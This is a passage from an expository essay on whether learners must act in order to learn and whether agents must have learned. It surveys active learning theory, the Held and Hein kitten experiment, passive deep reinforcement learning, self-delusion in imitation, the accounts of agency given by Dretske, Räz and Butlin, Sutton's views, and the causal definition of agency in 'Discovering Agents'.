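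*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) compares active and passive learning in general by the number of labels each needs in the worst case. Active learning never needs more, because an active learner can request every label and then do what the passive learner would have done. When one of the rules under consideration is exactly right, active learning needs clearly fewer labels if a quantity called the star number is much smaller than d/ε. The star number is, roughly, the largest number of cases for which some rule can be paired, for each case, with another rule that differs from it on that case alone. The quantity d is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For both thresholds and single stretches, d is 1, so d/ε is 1,000 when ε is one in a thousand. The star number is 2 for thresholds and about 1,000 for the stretches.

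*Activized Learning* (2011) describes procedures that turn passive algorithms into active ones that need fewer labels, though here too the size of the gain varies. Noise can also shrink the gain. Zhu observes that most earlier guarantees assumed fairly clean labels and simple classes of rules. He lets the learner abstain, with a penalty, when it is uncertain, and so recovers the exponential savings without assuming fairly clean labels.

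### Is choosing a question an action?

A learner that picks its questions is no longer passive, because its outputs affect its later inputs. If a thermostat counts as an agent, the threshold learner perhaps does too, since it asks about the midpoint to narrow the gap. Its questions affect the labeller but not the threshold.

Suppose a learner can look up the state of the lamps in any past minute, and it picks minutes in which X was on. It will find Y on in 90 per cent of them, whichever of the three wirings is behind the panel. Choosing which minutes to look up can greatly reduce how many it needs, but the learner can't tell the wirings apart unless something forces a lamp on or off.

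A passive learner can also learn from fewer examples if someone else chooses them. A teacher who already knew the threshold could supply one example just below it and one just above, and the learner would need no others.

### Kittens and networks in tandem

What a learner gets from data may depend on whether it produced the data itself. Richard Held and Alan Hein published the classic experiment on this in 1963. According to Bermejo et al. (2020), Held and Hein placed kittens in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked freely, and a mechanism transmitted its movements to the other, which could not move itself around but received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the passengers showed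 no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-generated movement is crucial for the development of visual perception.

Both kittens saw the same things, but only the walking kitten could connect what it saw with its own steps. The test measured behaviour, so a kitten that perceived the drop but had never learned to guide its feet by sight might also have failed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that moving helps a kitten learn to guide its movements by sight, but weaker evidence about perception on its own.

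Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two neural networks that had the same design but different random starting values. The active network played Atari video games and learned from the results. The passive network received the same batches of data in the same order but played only in separate test sessions, which were not used to train it. Each network estimated how much future reward every available action would bring and, when tested, mostly took the action with the highest estimate. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn to play from data that had been enough for the active network.

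They then made the task easier by training a single network, copying it, and freezing the original, which kept playing without learning. The copy kept training on data from the original's play. Although it started with the same policy that produced this data, its play collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The passive network had more information than the kitten in the carousel. Its data included the actions taken and the rewards they earned, so it had records of interventions. But it didn't have enough data on actions that its partner rarely took. A network has to extrapolate to estimate the value of these actions, and sometimes its estimate is much too high. An active network that overrates an action will take it, get less reward than predicted, and lower the estimate. A passive network never takes the action during training, so the error stays. Consistent with this explanation, the passive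 network did relatively better when the active one played more randomly. When 10 to 20 per cent of the passive network's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and with an even mixture it vanished.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that this kind of network is unstable on almost any fixed body of data, and that learning from its own mistakes is mostly necessary to keep it stable. The conjecture concerns one family of learning methods. They note that a learner that stores a separate estimate for every situation and action can avoid the problem, given enough data. Training the passive network to copy its partner's estimates for all actions also greatly narrowed the gap, and closed it in some games. The experiment shows that passive learning was difficult for these networks, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

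### Mistaking a choice for evidence

A learner that has only watched can also make mistakes when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It learns that both boxes are opened equally often and that the opened box always contains the prize, which is entirely correct as a prediction about the expert.

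Now let the predictor choose a box by imitating the expert. It picks either box with probability 1/2. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it infers that the prize must be in the box it picked:

P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the prize's position caused it, but the prize's position doesn't cause the predictor's choice. The records don't rule out a world in which the prize moves to whichever box somebody opens, though, and in that world the answer 1 would be correct. As with the lamps, the right answer depends on a causal structure that the observations don't determine.

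The error can persist despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues also modelled a gambling machine with five arms, the best of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If an imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, the loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, against any other arm, to a third (0.25/0.75). But if the imitator also counts its own pull as evidence, that multiplies the odds by six (0.6/0.1), so the odds double overall despite the loss. In one run of 20 rounds, such an imitator pulled arm 3 in all but one round, although it won only five times and arm 1 was the best. Two of three such runs settled on a wrong arm. In three runs where the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up pulling the best arm almost every time. These runs illustrate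 the mechanism but are too few to measure how common the error is.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that requires an expert to be present during training. The learner chooses an action, the expert reveals what it would have done in the same situation, and training adjusts the learner towards the expert's choice. Recorded demonstrations cannot, in general, replace the expert. If the learner departs from a recording, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Another recording that begins with the learner's action may come from a case where the prize was somewhere else, so adding recordings doesn't remove the problem. The problem disappears if the learner can see what the expert knew, for example from a label on the box that shows where the prize is.

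The predictor had watched enough to learn everything it needed to predict the expert. Self-delusion arises only when the predictor acts and misreads its own choices, so it is not an objection to learning by watching itself.

### Learning to experiment by watching experiments

A passive learner whose records show somebody running experiments may learn the method as well as the results. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this happens. The task had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links among them in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects. It then received a target variable and chose the intervention that would make that variable as large as possible. A neural network was trained only to imitate recordings of this expert, so its own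 actions never affected its training data.

In the training recordings, D never had any effect on E, directly or through other variables. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act for itself in episodes where D was a strong influence on E, and gave it E as the target. The network ran the experiments, used what they revealed about D, and earned close to the maximum reward, whereas a network that had only memorised causal links would have had no reason to use D. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple rules of thumb or correlations. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the network learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations that had not occurred in training.

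This fits the finding about self-delusion, because the expert had no hidden knowledge. It began each episode without knowing the links, and everything it discovered appeared in the recording. The network learned a strategy from passive training, but it learned the links in a new episode through its own interventions. Follow-up tests confirmed that observing was not enough at this stage.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict the next word of text. They gave it four worked examples of a task that involves finding out whether colour, shape or texture earns a reward. In the examples only two of these ever mattered, and the model then had to discover that the third did. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations and reasoning. The text that language models learn from contains many accounts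 of experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental, not observational, for someone who only reads the paper.

They caution that their causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that the range of possible experiments was narrow. They also expect learners with some active training to develop more robust strategies.

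### When the learner has to act for itself

Mitchell's conclusion that systems which only receive data can't become generally intelligent doesn't follow from his premise about causes alone. It also requires that the data contain no usable interventions by anyone else, and that the learner have no background assumptions that could make up for this. Neither condition holds for a system that reads about other people's experiments. Bengio's view that a learner needs interaction to build a model of the world has better support. A learner that chooses its questions can need ten labels instead of a thousand, and a little of its own play can make a failing network succeed. But these results mostly show that interaction makes learning more efficient, not that it is necessary.

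A learner has to act for itself when it meets something new. If no person or accident has ever forced a lamp on a particular panel to light, and nothing else is known about how the panel works, then the answer isn't recorded anywhere. The learner can still predict the lamps as well as anyone, but it has to connect the battery to find out which one drives the other.

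## Whether an agent must have learned

A learner sometimes has to act to get information that nobody has recorded. Acting in pursuit of a goal might also require having learned. A thermostat seems to be a counterexample, since it acts on a room and never improves, though some philosophers deny that it is an agent because its rule came from an engineer and not from experience.

### The bird and the red pellets

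Fred Dretske developed an influential argument of this kind in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and in later articles, including *Machines, plants and animals* (1999). According to Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Dretske took an action to be behaviour controlled by thought. A thought must do more than cause behaviour to control it. If a brick made in Hoboken breaks a window, where the brick was made has nothing to do with why the window broke. Dretske worried, in a passage quoted in *It Is What You Think*, that the fact that something is a belief might be just as irrelevant to the movement it causes.

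He thought that learning could make the content of a belief relevant. On his account, an output of type B is an action when three conditions hold:

1. Internal states of type R tend to occur when the environment has some feature E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states tend to occur when E is present.

His account fits a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at a pellet and finds it good to eat. After a few such meals, its brain has connected this state to pecking. The connection formed because pecking in that state led to food, which happened because the state occurs when pellets are there. If the state had instead occurred in front of red gravel, no connection would have formed. So the link between the state and the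 pellets helps explain why the state now makes the bird peck.

Dretske concluded that the state has come to represent red pellets. It can now also misrepresent, as when the bird pecks at a red button.

Dretske distinguished the event that triggers a movement from whatever made that event able to trigger it. The sight of a pellet triggers a bird's peck today, but it has that effect because of what the bird learned last week. A cold room triggers a thermostat to turn on the heating because a factory built the thermostat to respond that way. Dretske's example from nature is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside the plant must track the season and cause the change, but the plant never learned to respond to that state.

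Dretske (1993), in *Can intelligence be artificial?*, concluded from this requirement that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible. He argued that genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning, and that nothing artificial is a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske's own book discusses artificial networks that learn. An engineer who builds a network and lets it learn has not supplied the connections it ends up with.

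### Control and the invasion game

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, reaches a similar conclusion from a premise about control. An agent needs control over what it does, so the mechanism behind its behaviour has to be its own. He proposes that a mechanism becomes a system's own only through learning. By this standard, a newborn child is not yet an agent but becomes one by acting on the world and noticing what happens in response.

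He illustrates the idea with a computer model called projective simulation, applied to the "invasion game". An attacker shows an arrow and then moves one step left or right. The defender blocks the attack by moving the same way, but at the start it has no information about what the arrows mean. The defender's program holds a weight for every pairing of an arrow with a move, and all the weights start at 1. The probability of a move is its weight divided by the total for that arrow, so at first each move has a probability of 1/2. A successful block adds 1 to the weight for that arrow and move. After one success with the right-pointing arrow, the probability of moving right is 2/3, and after 19 successes it is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. The program can also forget, which gradually returns every weight towards 1 over successive rounds.

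After 250 rounds, the meaning of the arrows reverses. Räz compares the learning defender with one that always follows the arrows and one that moves at random.

| Defender | Share of attacks blocked before the reversal | Just after it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired to follow the arrows | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Learning | Rises from 50% to over 90% | Under 10% | Returns to its earlier level |

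Performance collapses after the reversal because the weights are still 20 and 1, so the program chooses the old move, which is now wrong, with probability 20/21 and the right one with probability only 1/21. It recovers because the old move no longer earns rewards. If each weight loses 2 per cent of its excess over 1 in every round, the 20 shrinks to about 3.5 in 100 rounds, and the other move's weight grows each time the program happens to choose it. A program that forgets faster recovers sooner, but its best performance is lower because it also forgets useful things.

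On Räz's reading, the hard-wired defender is not an agent because its designers determined everything it does, and neither is the random one, because chance alone determines its moves. The learning defender doesn't act in its first few rounds either, since its outputs then come from its designers' settings and a random number. Later, its weights reflect its own interactions with the attacker. Räz regards these weights as very simple reasons that belong to the program, and the moves they produce as rudimentary actions.

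Only the learning defender recovers in the comparison, which seems to favour learning, but a defender can recover without projective simulation. Räz describes an improved hard-wired defender that repeats a move while it succeeds and switches after a failure. It copes with the reversal after one failed block for each arrow. He still denies that it is an agent, because its designers fixed its response to every possible history. He adds that genuine learning must change the mechanism itself.

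This distinction is hard to maintain. The improved defender learns by the textbook definition because its success rate rises with experience. The designers of the learning defender also fixed a rule in advance, which assigns a probability to each move after every possible history. Räz admits that this learning rule, like the layout of the network, is up to the designers. He suggests letting the program do more of the design, for instance by adding its own categories, such as "any red arrow". That makes control a matter of degree, and it becomes unclear why a simple switching rule should have none.

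Some of his other cases show that learning is useful, but not that agency requires it. In a maze with a hidden target, a program could store the shortest path to every possible target. On a 10 by 10 grid without walls, that means 99 paths. But if any square may contain a wall, there are 2^100 possible layouts, more than 10^30, and no memory could hold a path for each. The learning program doesn't need to store them all. In one maze, its average journey fell from several hundred steps to about 15, when the shortest possible was 14. This gives an engineer facing such mazes a strong reason to build a learner, but it doesn't show whether a program with all the paths in memory would be acting.

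In another of Räz's cases, every arrow is a colour the defender has never seen. A program that stores a separate weight for each combination of colour and direction never meets the same combination twice, so its moves stay random. A program that can group arrows by direction learns what to do. Räz concludes that only the second program is a candidate for agency in this environment, although the first could become one if colours were repeated. On his account, whether a program is an agent depends partly on whether it can learn in its environment.

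Control might also come from something other than learning. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as internal control*, attribute it to internal organisation. In their account, things that pursue goals are directed by larger structures, called fields, and a thing is an agent when enough of this structure lies inside it. Its degree of agency depends on how many levels the internal structure has and how deep they go. If they are right, agency depends on how the system is organised now, and it seems that evolution or an engineer could in principle have produced the same organisation.

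### Why AlexNet is not an agent

Butlin accepts that agents must have learned but thinks that Dretske's conditions admit too many systems. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives a picture, assigns a probability to each category and then receives the correct label. An algorithm adjusts the network to make the correct answer more likely next time. Eventually some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". The pattern came to cause that output because it occurs when the picture shows a panda. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, as the bird does.

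Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. It performs a function, but so does a heart, and a heart is not an agent. What it lacks, on Butlin's view, is instrumental behaviour, which is output produced because it helps to bring about a later result. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on the next picture, and its training takes no account of such effects anyway. He therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

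1. Some of its outputs depend selectively on its inputs because of a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs lead to later inputs influences it, and its function is to obtain more of some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction.

The learning itself has to favour outputs because of their later effects. A system doesn't qualify if it meets these conditions only through unrelated parts of its history.

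Butlin illustrates this with a program called DQN, which learned to play Atari games at a human level. DQN uses temporal-difference learning, in which a program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it calculates an error:

error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action that looks best there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The program then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one.

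Suppose that a robot starts at a fork. Going left earns 1 point and ends the run. Going right earns nothing and leads to a door. Opening the door earns 10 points, and leaving it shut earns nothing, and either choice ends the run. Let γ be 0.9, let all estimates start at 0, and let the program correct half of each error. If the robot goes right and opens the door on its first three runs, the estimates change like this:

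| After run | Going right at the fork | Opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

On the first run, going right produces no error, because the robot gets no reward and the estimate for the door is still 0. Opening the door then produces an error of 10, and half of that is added to the door's estimate, raising it to 5. On the second run, the robot again gets no reward for going right, but the error is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for going right rises to 2.25. With enough runs, the estimates approach 9 for going right and 10 for opening the door, while the estimate for going left can't exceed 1. The robot therefore comes to prefer going right because of the 10 points behind the door, whereas a learner that considered only the immediate reward would go left.

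Other reinforcement learning methods also meet the second condition. Some record the total reward that follows each choice and average it over many runs. R-Max learns tables of what each action leads to and the reward it brings, and uses them to compare sequences of future steps before it selects an action.

Butlin applies his account to a range of systems:

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
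| A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Generally no | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
| A planner whose programmer supplied the model of the environment | No | It doesn't learn |
| A network trained on labelled examples to copy an agent's choices | No | Its training is insensitive to what the choices lead to |
| A reinforcement learner before training | Not yet | Learning doesn't yet explain its outputs |
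| A reinforcement learner with a frozen policy | Yes | Learning from later rewards still explains its outputs |
| A language model trained only to predict text | No | In training, its outputs don't affect its inputs |

The verdict on slot machine tasks (which researchers call bandit problems) also applies to Räz's main example. In the basic invasion game, the defender's move earns its reward at once and doesn't affect which arrow comes next. Learning to block attacks is therefore no more instrumental than learning which slot machine pays best, so the defender, which Räz describes as a rudimentary agent, fails Butlin's test. The maze program does better because its moves determine where it stands next, and when it reaches the target, its learning rule also gives credit to earlier moves, with more credit for recent ones.

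For frozen policies, Butlin considers an alternative on which an agent is anything with the capacity to learn in the right way. A reinforcement learner would then be an agent before its first run and would stop being one when engineers froze it. He prefers to define actions first and call anything that performs them an agent. An output is an action if the right kind of process explains it, and freezing a policy doesn't change where the policy came from. The robot that has learned to go right still does so because going right led to the 10 points. (Kenton and colleagues reach the opposite verdict, since their definition requires a readiness to change policy that freezing removes.)

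Butlin's verdict on copies is less convincing. A network trained to copy the robot gets examples that pair the fork with "right" and the door with "open", and it would train the same way if those labels were arbitrary. Butlin concludes that talk of instrumental value here only adds an interpretation to the data. That seems fair for the robot's copy. But the training of Lampinen and colleagues' imitation experimenter also took no account of the effects of its outputs, and its later choices still depended on what its own experiments showed about those effects.

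Butlin sees language models that only predict text as a similar case. The people who wrote the text often chose their words for a later effect, but the model is trained only to match the next word. When the finished model writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so planning ahead could be useful, but Butlin argues that the model had no occasion to learn to do this. Some translation programs compare whole sentences before they output one, but he doesn't count that as agency, because they don't select the sentence for its effect on future inputs. He allows that a chatbot could take instrumental actions if it predicted a user's replies, evaluated the conversations that might follow and chose its words accordingly. His conclusion doesn't extend to models that developers train further with rewards.

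### Could evolution or design do the same work?

Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that Dretske gives no clear reason why learning must connect the internal state to the behaviour, when evolution or a designer could do so. A second bird, for example, might hatch with the connection between red pellets and pecking already in place, because ancestors with that connection left more offspring. Its visual state also occurs when red pellets are there, and this also helps to explain why birds of its kind peck in that state, though the explanation covers many generations instead of a week.

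A defender of Dretske could reply that selection explains why the population contains such birds, not why this particular bird is wired as it is. But the bird inherited its wiring from parents that survived by eating red pellets, and it's not obvious why an explanation of its behaviour must begin when it hatched.

One reason Butlin considers for requiring agents to learn is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents. He calls this simple but unsatisfying, and it can only persuade people who are already sure that plants and thermostats are not agents. Another is that agents must be autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense, meaning somewhat independent of what their designers knew. But Russell and Norvig still count a system that relies entirely on built-in knowledge as an agent, though one that lacks autonomy. Butlin grants that the learning requirement needs more defence than this,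 and he adopts it so that he can concentrate on AlexNet.

Butlin's own theory of goals makes Dennett's objection harder to answer. He compares learning with natural selection, since both preserve some features and discard others because of their effects. On a common theory in the philosophy of biology, a heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped helped earlier animals to reproduce, and this history makes it possible for a heart to malfunction. Butlin extends the idea to learning, and says that having a goal requires a particular kind of history of learning or selection. Suppose that birds that hide seeds in autumn survive the winter more often, until hiding seeds becomes innate. The behaviour exists because of its effects months later, although no living bird learned it. If a suitable history of selection can provide a goal, these birds may have one, and Butlin's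 formal definition excludes them only because it requires learning.

*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) distinguishes two ways a system can come to represent something. It can acquire a new internal state that represents it, or a state it already has can begin to represent it. An engineer could therefore install states that represent nothing at first but will predictably come to represent something and influence behaviour accordingly. On this view, the machine may need contact with the world before its states have content, but it doesn't have to build the states itself.

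### A duplicate without a history

Philosophers test historical theories with swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman walks to the nearest town and avoids traffic on the way. It never learned to do this, so a theory that requires a history of learning implies that it isn't acting. Butlin accepts that swampman would not be an agent at first, but would become one as new learning came to explain more of what it did.

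The robot at the fork gives a less fanciful version. It has two options at the fork and two at the door, so there are only four possible policies. One robot can learn "go right, then open the door" through temporal-difference learning. An engineer can program the same policy into a second robot, and a third can get it from a random draw, with a one in four chance. Once their policies are frozen, the three robots behave identically in every situation they could meet, including any in which the policy fails. Under Butlin's definition, only the robot that learned its policy is an agent.

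Supporters of historical theories can point out that we already accept that origin alone can make two things different in kind, as with a banknote and a perfect forgery. Butlin also argues from the examples of AlexNet and DQN. Neither does much reasoning when it produces an output, so a theory based only on what happens at that moment has trouble telling them apart. Their training explains the difference, because it kept DQN's outputs for what they led to and AlexNet's for being correct at the time.

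But DQN and AlexNet also differ in a way that doesn't depend on their history. DQN's moves change what appears on the screen next in ways that raise the score, whereas AlexNet's labels don't change the next picture. This difference would also put the robot with the lucky policy in the same group as DQN.

Swampman is a harder case for Räz. His argument works best when somebody else is in control, as the designers are with the hard-wired defender. Nobody designed swampman, so there is no one else its mechanism could belong to. Swampman also differs from Räz's random defender, which makes a new random choice in every round. Chance produced swampman's brain once, and after that its movements depend on what it sees and remembers as reliably as anybody's.

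### A planner with a perfect map

Swampman is improbable, and many people distrust their intuitions about it, but planners are ordinary programs. Suppose a programmer gives the robot a complete and correct map of the fork, the door and the rewards. Before moving, the robot compares its options. Going left is worth 1, and going right and then opening the door is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot goes right.

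Temporal-difference learning would approach these same figures after many runs, but the planner gets them without any. It goes right because of what it can do next, which is what instrumental behaviour means. If the programmer changed the map so that the door led to nothing, the planner would go left on its next run. The frozen policy has a stored preference for going right and makes no such comparison, so it would go right whatever the map showed.

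Butlin nevertheless counts the frozen policy as an agent but not the planner, because planners don't learn and have little autonomy. He recognises that a robot programmed to take an efficient route through a particular maze would produce instrumental outputs without learning. In his conclusion, he writes that an agent's dispositions must come from "processes of learning or reasoning" that are sensitive to instrumental value. A planner would qualify as an agent under that wording.

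The planner depends entirely on its map, and if the map is wrong, it will keep walking to a door that isn't there. This is a serious practical weakness, but the frozen policy has it too. An objection that applied only to the planner would have to be about who supplied the information, and we normally think people are still acting when they follow a map somebody else drew.

So the planner is a better counterexample than the thermostat. It acts on its environment and selects its actions for their later results, but it has never learned anything. An agent need not have learned if we define it as something that acts in pursuit of a goal, no matter who set the goal.

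### The textbook view and Sutton's

Textbook usage is more permissive still. Russell and Norvig's reflex agents follow fixed rules and need neither learn nor plan. The 2012 paper that introduced projective simulation, which Räz draws on, also calls programs that only plan or follow rules artificial agents, and reserves "learning agent" for those that acquire their behaviour through rewards. Barandiaran and colleagues set stricter conditions, which their example of a swimming bacterium meets, but even these don't require an agent to improve.

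Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, connects goals and learning more closely. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called having a goal the essence of intelligence: "You have to have goals or you're just a behaving system." When Patel suggested that a language model has the goal of predicting the next word, Sutton replied that this isn't a goal because predicting words doesn't influence them. The halving learner is not an agent for much the same reason.

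He means temporal-difference learning, which he explained with chess. A player wants to win, but the result comes only at the end, so the player learns to predict it from the position. Capturing a piece raises the prediction, and the rise immediately reinforces the moves that led to the capture.

Sutton restated his position in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He said "All learning is continual" and objected to language models whose weights never change once people are using them. His reason is what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. Any agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

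This argument is that agents need to learn in order to do well in a large world. It doesn't imply that a system without learning has no goals. In the interview with Patel, Sutton accepted that a program working on a mathematical problem can have the goal of finding a proof, and he compared what it does to standard planning. He told Sequoia Capital that planning works in mathematics and board games because people already know the rules that lead from one state to the next. He thinks the field still lacks a system that learns its own model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be odd exceptions. R-Max is an exception for environments small enough to fit in a table. Javed added the qualification that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered for itself.

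Sutton's position is therefore compatible with treating the planner as an agent. The robot's world is small enough to map completely, so learning would add nothing. A map of a city can't be complete, and it would soon be out of date if the planner never learned.

### What the word "agent" is for

Everyone in this debate could agree about how the robots at the fork got their policies and what they will do next, and still disagree about which of them are agents. No experiment on the robots would settle that disagreement, so to that extent the dispute is about what the word "agent" is for.

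Different uses call for different definitions. Räz starts from debates about free will and moral responsibility, where it matters whether behaviour comes from the agent or from somebody who programmed it. Dretske wanted to know how the content of a thought can help explain a movement, and a history of learning gives one answer. Butlin wants to separate the standards that apply to agents from those that apply to hearts and image classifiers. Russell and Norvig want a single framework for designing and comparing programs, so they have little reason to exclude any of them. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have usually taken intentional human action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency.

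The choice between definitions should depend on what the definition is for. Distinguishing a frozen robot from a duplicate with a different past doesn't help anyone predict what the robot will do, but that past may well matter to someone deciding whether to blame the robot or its programmer.

Some questions in the debate are factual, however. The record of a program's training shows whether it was rewarded for the later effects of its outputs. Experiments can test how well a system does in a complex environment without learning, and the results bear on Räz's claim about mazes and Sutton's about the big world. A system's history can also be evidence about its present behaviour. If a robot has spent thousands of runs collecting rewards that came only at the end, an observer has good reason to expect it to pass up 1 point now for 10 later. Reading the planner's code would justify the same expectation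 about the planner, even though it has no history of learning.

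## Agency as readiness to act differently if actions had different effects

At the fork, the planner would change its route if its map showed that the door led to nothing, but the frozen policy would not. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) uses this kind of difference as the test of agency. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects.

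This definition starts from Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent does things for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit, and it would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also produces an outcome somebody might want, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

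A definition of agency based only on a system's actual behaviour doesn't easily exclude a rock. Kenton and colleagues make this objection to a 2018 proposal by Orseau and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if citing an objective shortens the description of its behaviour. They add that the proposal doesn't work for a system with a single two-way choice, because the description of its behaviour can't be any shorter.

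### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that goes right can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, or it can slip to the left and find the cheese there instead:

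P(cheese | do(go right)) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | do(go left)) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

Now suppose the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9. A mouse that adapts goes left and still gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time, while a mouse with a frozen policy of going right gets it only 30 per cent of the time.

The ice can change too. If the mouse slips three times out of four, it should step away from the cheese.

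| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that always heads for the side where the cheese usually is would do well in the first two rows and badly in the last two. It adapts to changes in where the cheese is but not to changes in what its own steps do.

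### Events and the rules behind them

Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable to describe the example. Object-level variables represent what happens: the mouse's choice, its new position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that determines it. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, DeepMind's plain-language account of the work, the three mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the iciness of the floor, and the distribution of the cheese.

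An ordinary causal diagram has arrows between events, such as from the mouse's choice to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues also allow arrows between mechanisms. An arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy means that changing where the cheese tends to be would change how the mouse chooses.

An experimenter can therefore intervene in two ways. She makes a pre-policy intervention if she changes the cheese distribution and the mouse knows this before it settles on a policy. She makes a post-policy intervention if she lets the mouse settle on its policy and then moves the cheese once without the mouse knowing. Even the best possible mouse goes the wrong way after a post-policy intervention, so only the response to a pre-policy intervention bears on whether a mouse is an agent.

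### How the algorithms label decisions and goals

To find the arrows, an experimenter takes each pair of variables, holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. In the mouse example, the policy responds to both the iciness and the cheese distribution. That doesn't yet reveal whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to be in a particular square. Kenton and colleagues settle this with two further checks on each variable whose mechanism affects the policy:

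- Does the policy still respond to that mechanism when the variable no longer has any effects of its own?
- Does the response disappear when the mouse's choice no longer has any effects?

If both answers are yes, they call the link between the two mechanisms terminal.

Getting the cheese passes both checks. It passes the first because it has no further effects in the model to cut off, and the policy still responds when the cheese distribution changes. It passes the second because the mouse would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved if the experimenter put it in a random square whatever it chose. Position fails the first check. If the mouse got cheese on a coin toss wherever it stood, it would stop adapting to the ice, so it cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

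A second algorithm then labels the variables. A terminal link runs from the mechanism of a utility, which is something the agent wants for its own sake, to the mechanism of a decision. Decisions and utilities connected by such links belong to the same agent. A third algorithm does the reverse, deriving the links between mechanisms from a diagram of decisions and utilities.

The second check also excludes the halving learner, so it is a learner but not an agent on this definition. If the target rule changes from "at least 3" to "at least 5" and the learner starts again, it ends up with a different rule, so its policy responds to the target rule. But it uses only the announced answers, so it would respond in the same way if its own answers had no effects, even on its score, or if somebody reversed the scoring so that wrong answers earned points.

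Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. Two of these are that every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, whatever changes the experimenter makes, and that no agent switches between equally good policies without a reason. The theorem therefore shows that the method finds ideal agents where they exist, but whether everything that passes the test should be called an agent remains a question about the definition. The method can also miscount agents when an assumption fails. For example, if a person and a robot share a single utility, the algorithm treats them as one agent.

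### Learning of a change, or hearing about it

The mouse can adapt only if it is aware of the change. Kenton and colleagues suppose that an experimenter repeatedly puts the mouse in the same three squares, and that it can adjust its policy based only on earlier episodes. A change to a mechanism lasts through all the episodes, whereas a change to an event affects only one episode, which takes place after the mouse's behaviour has settled.

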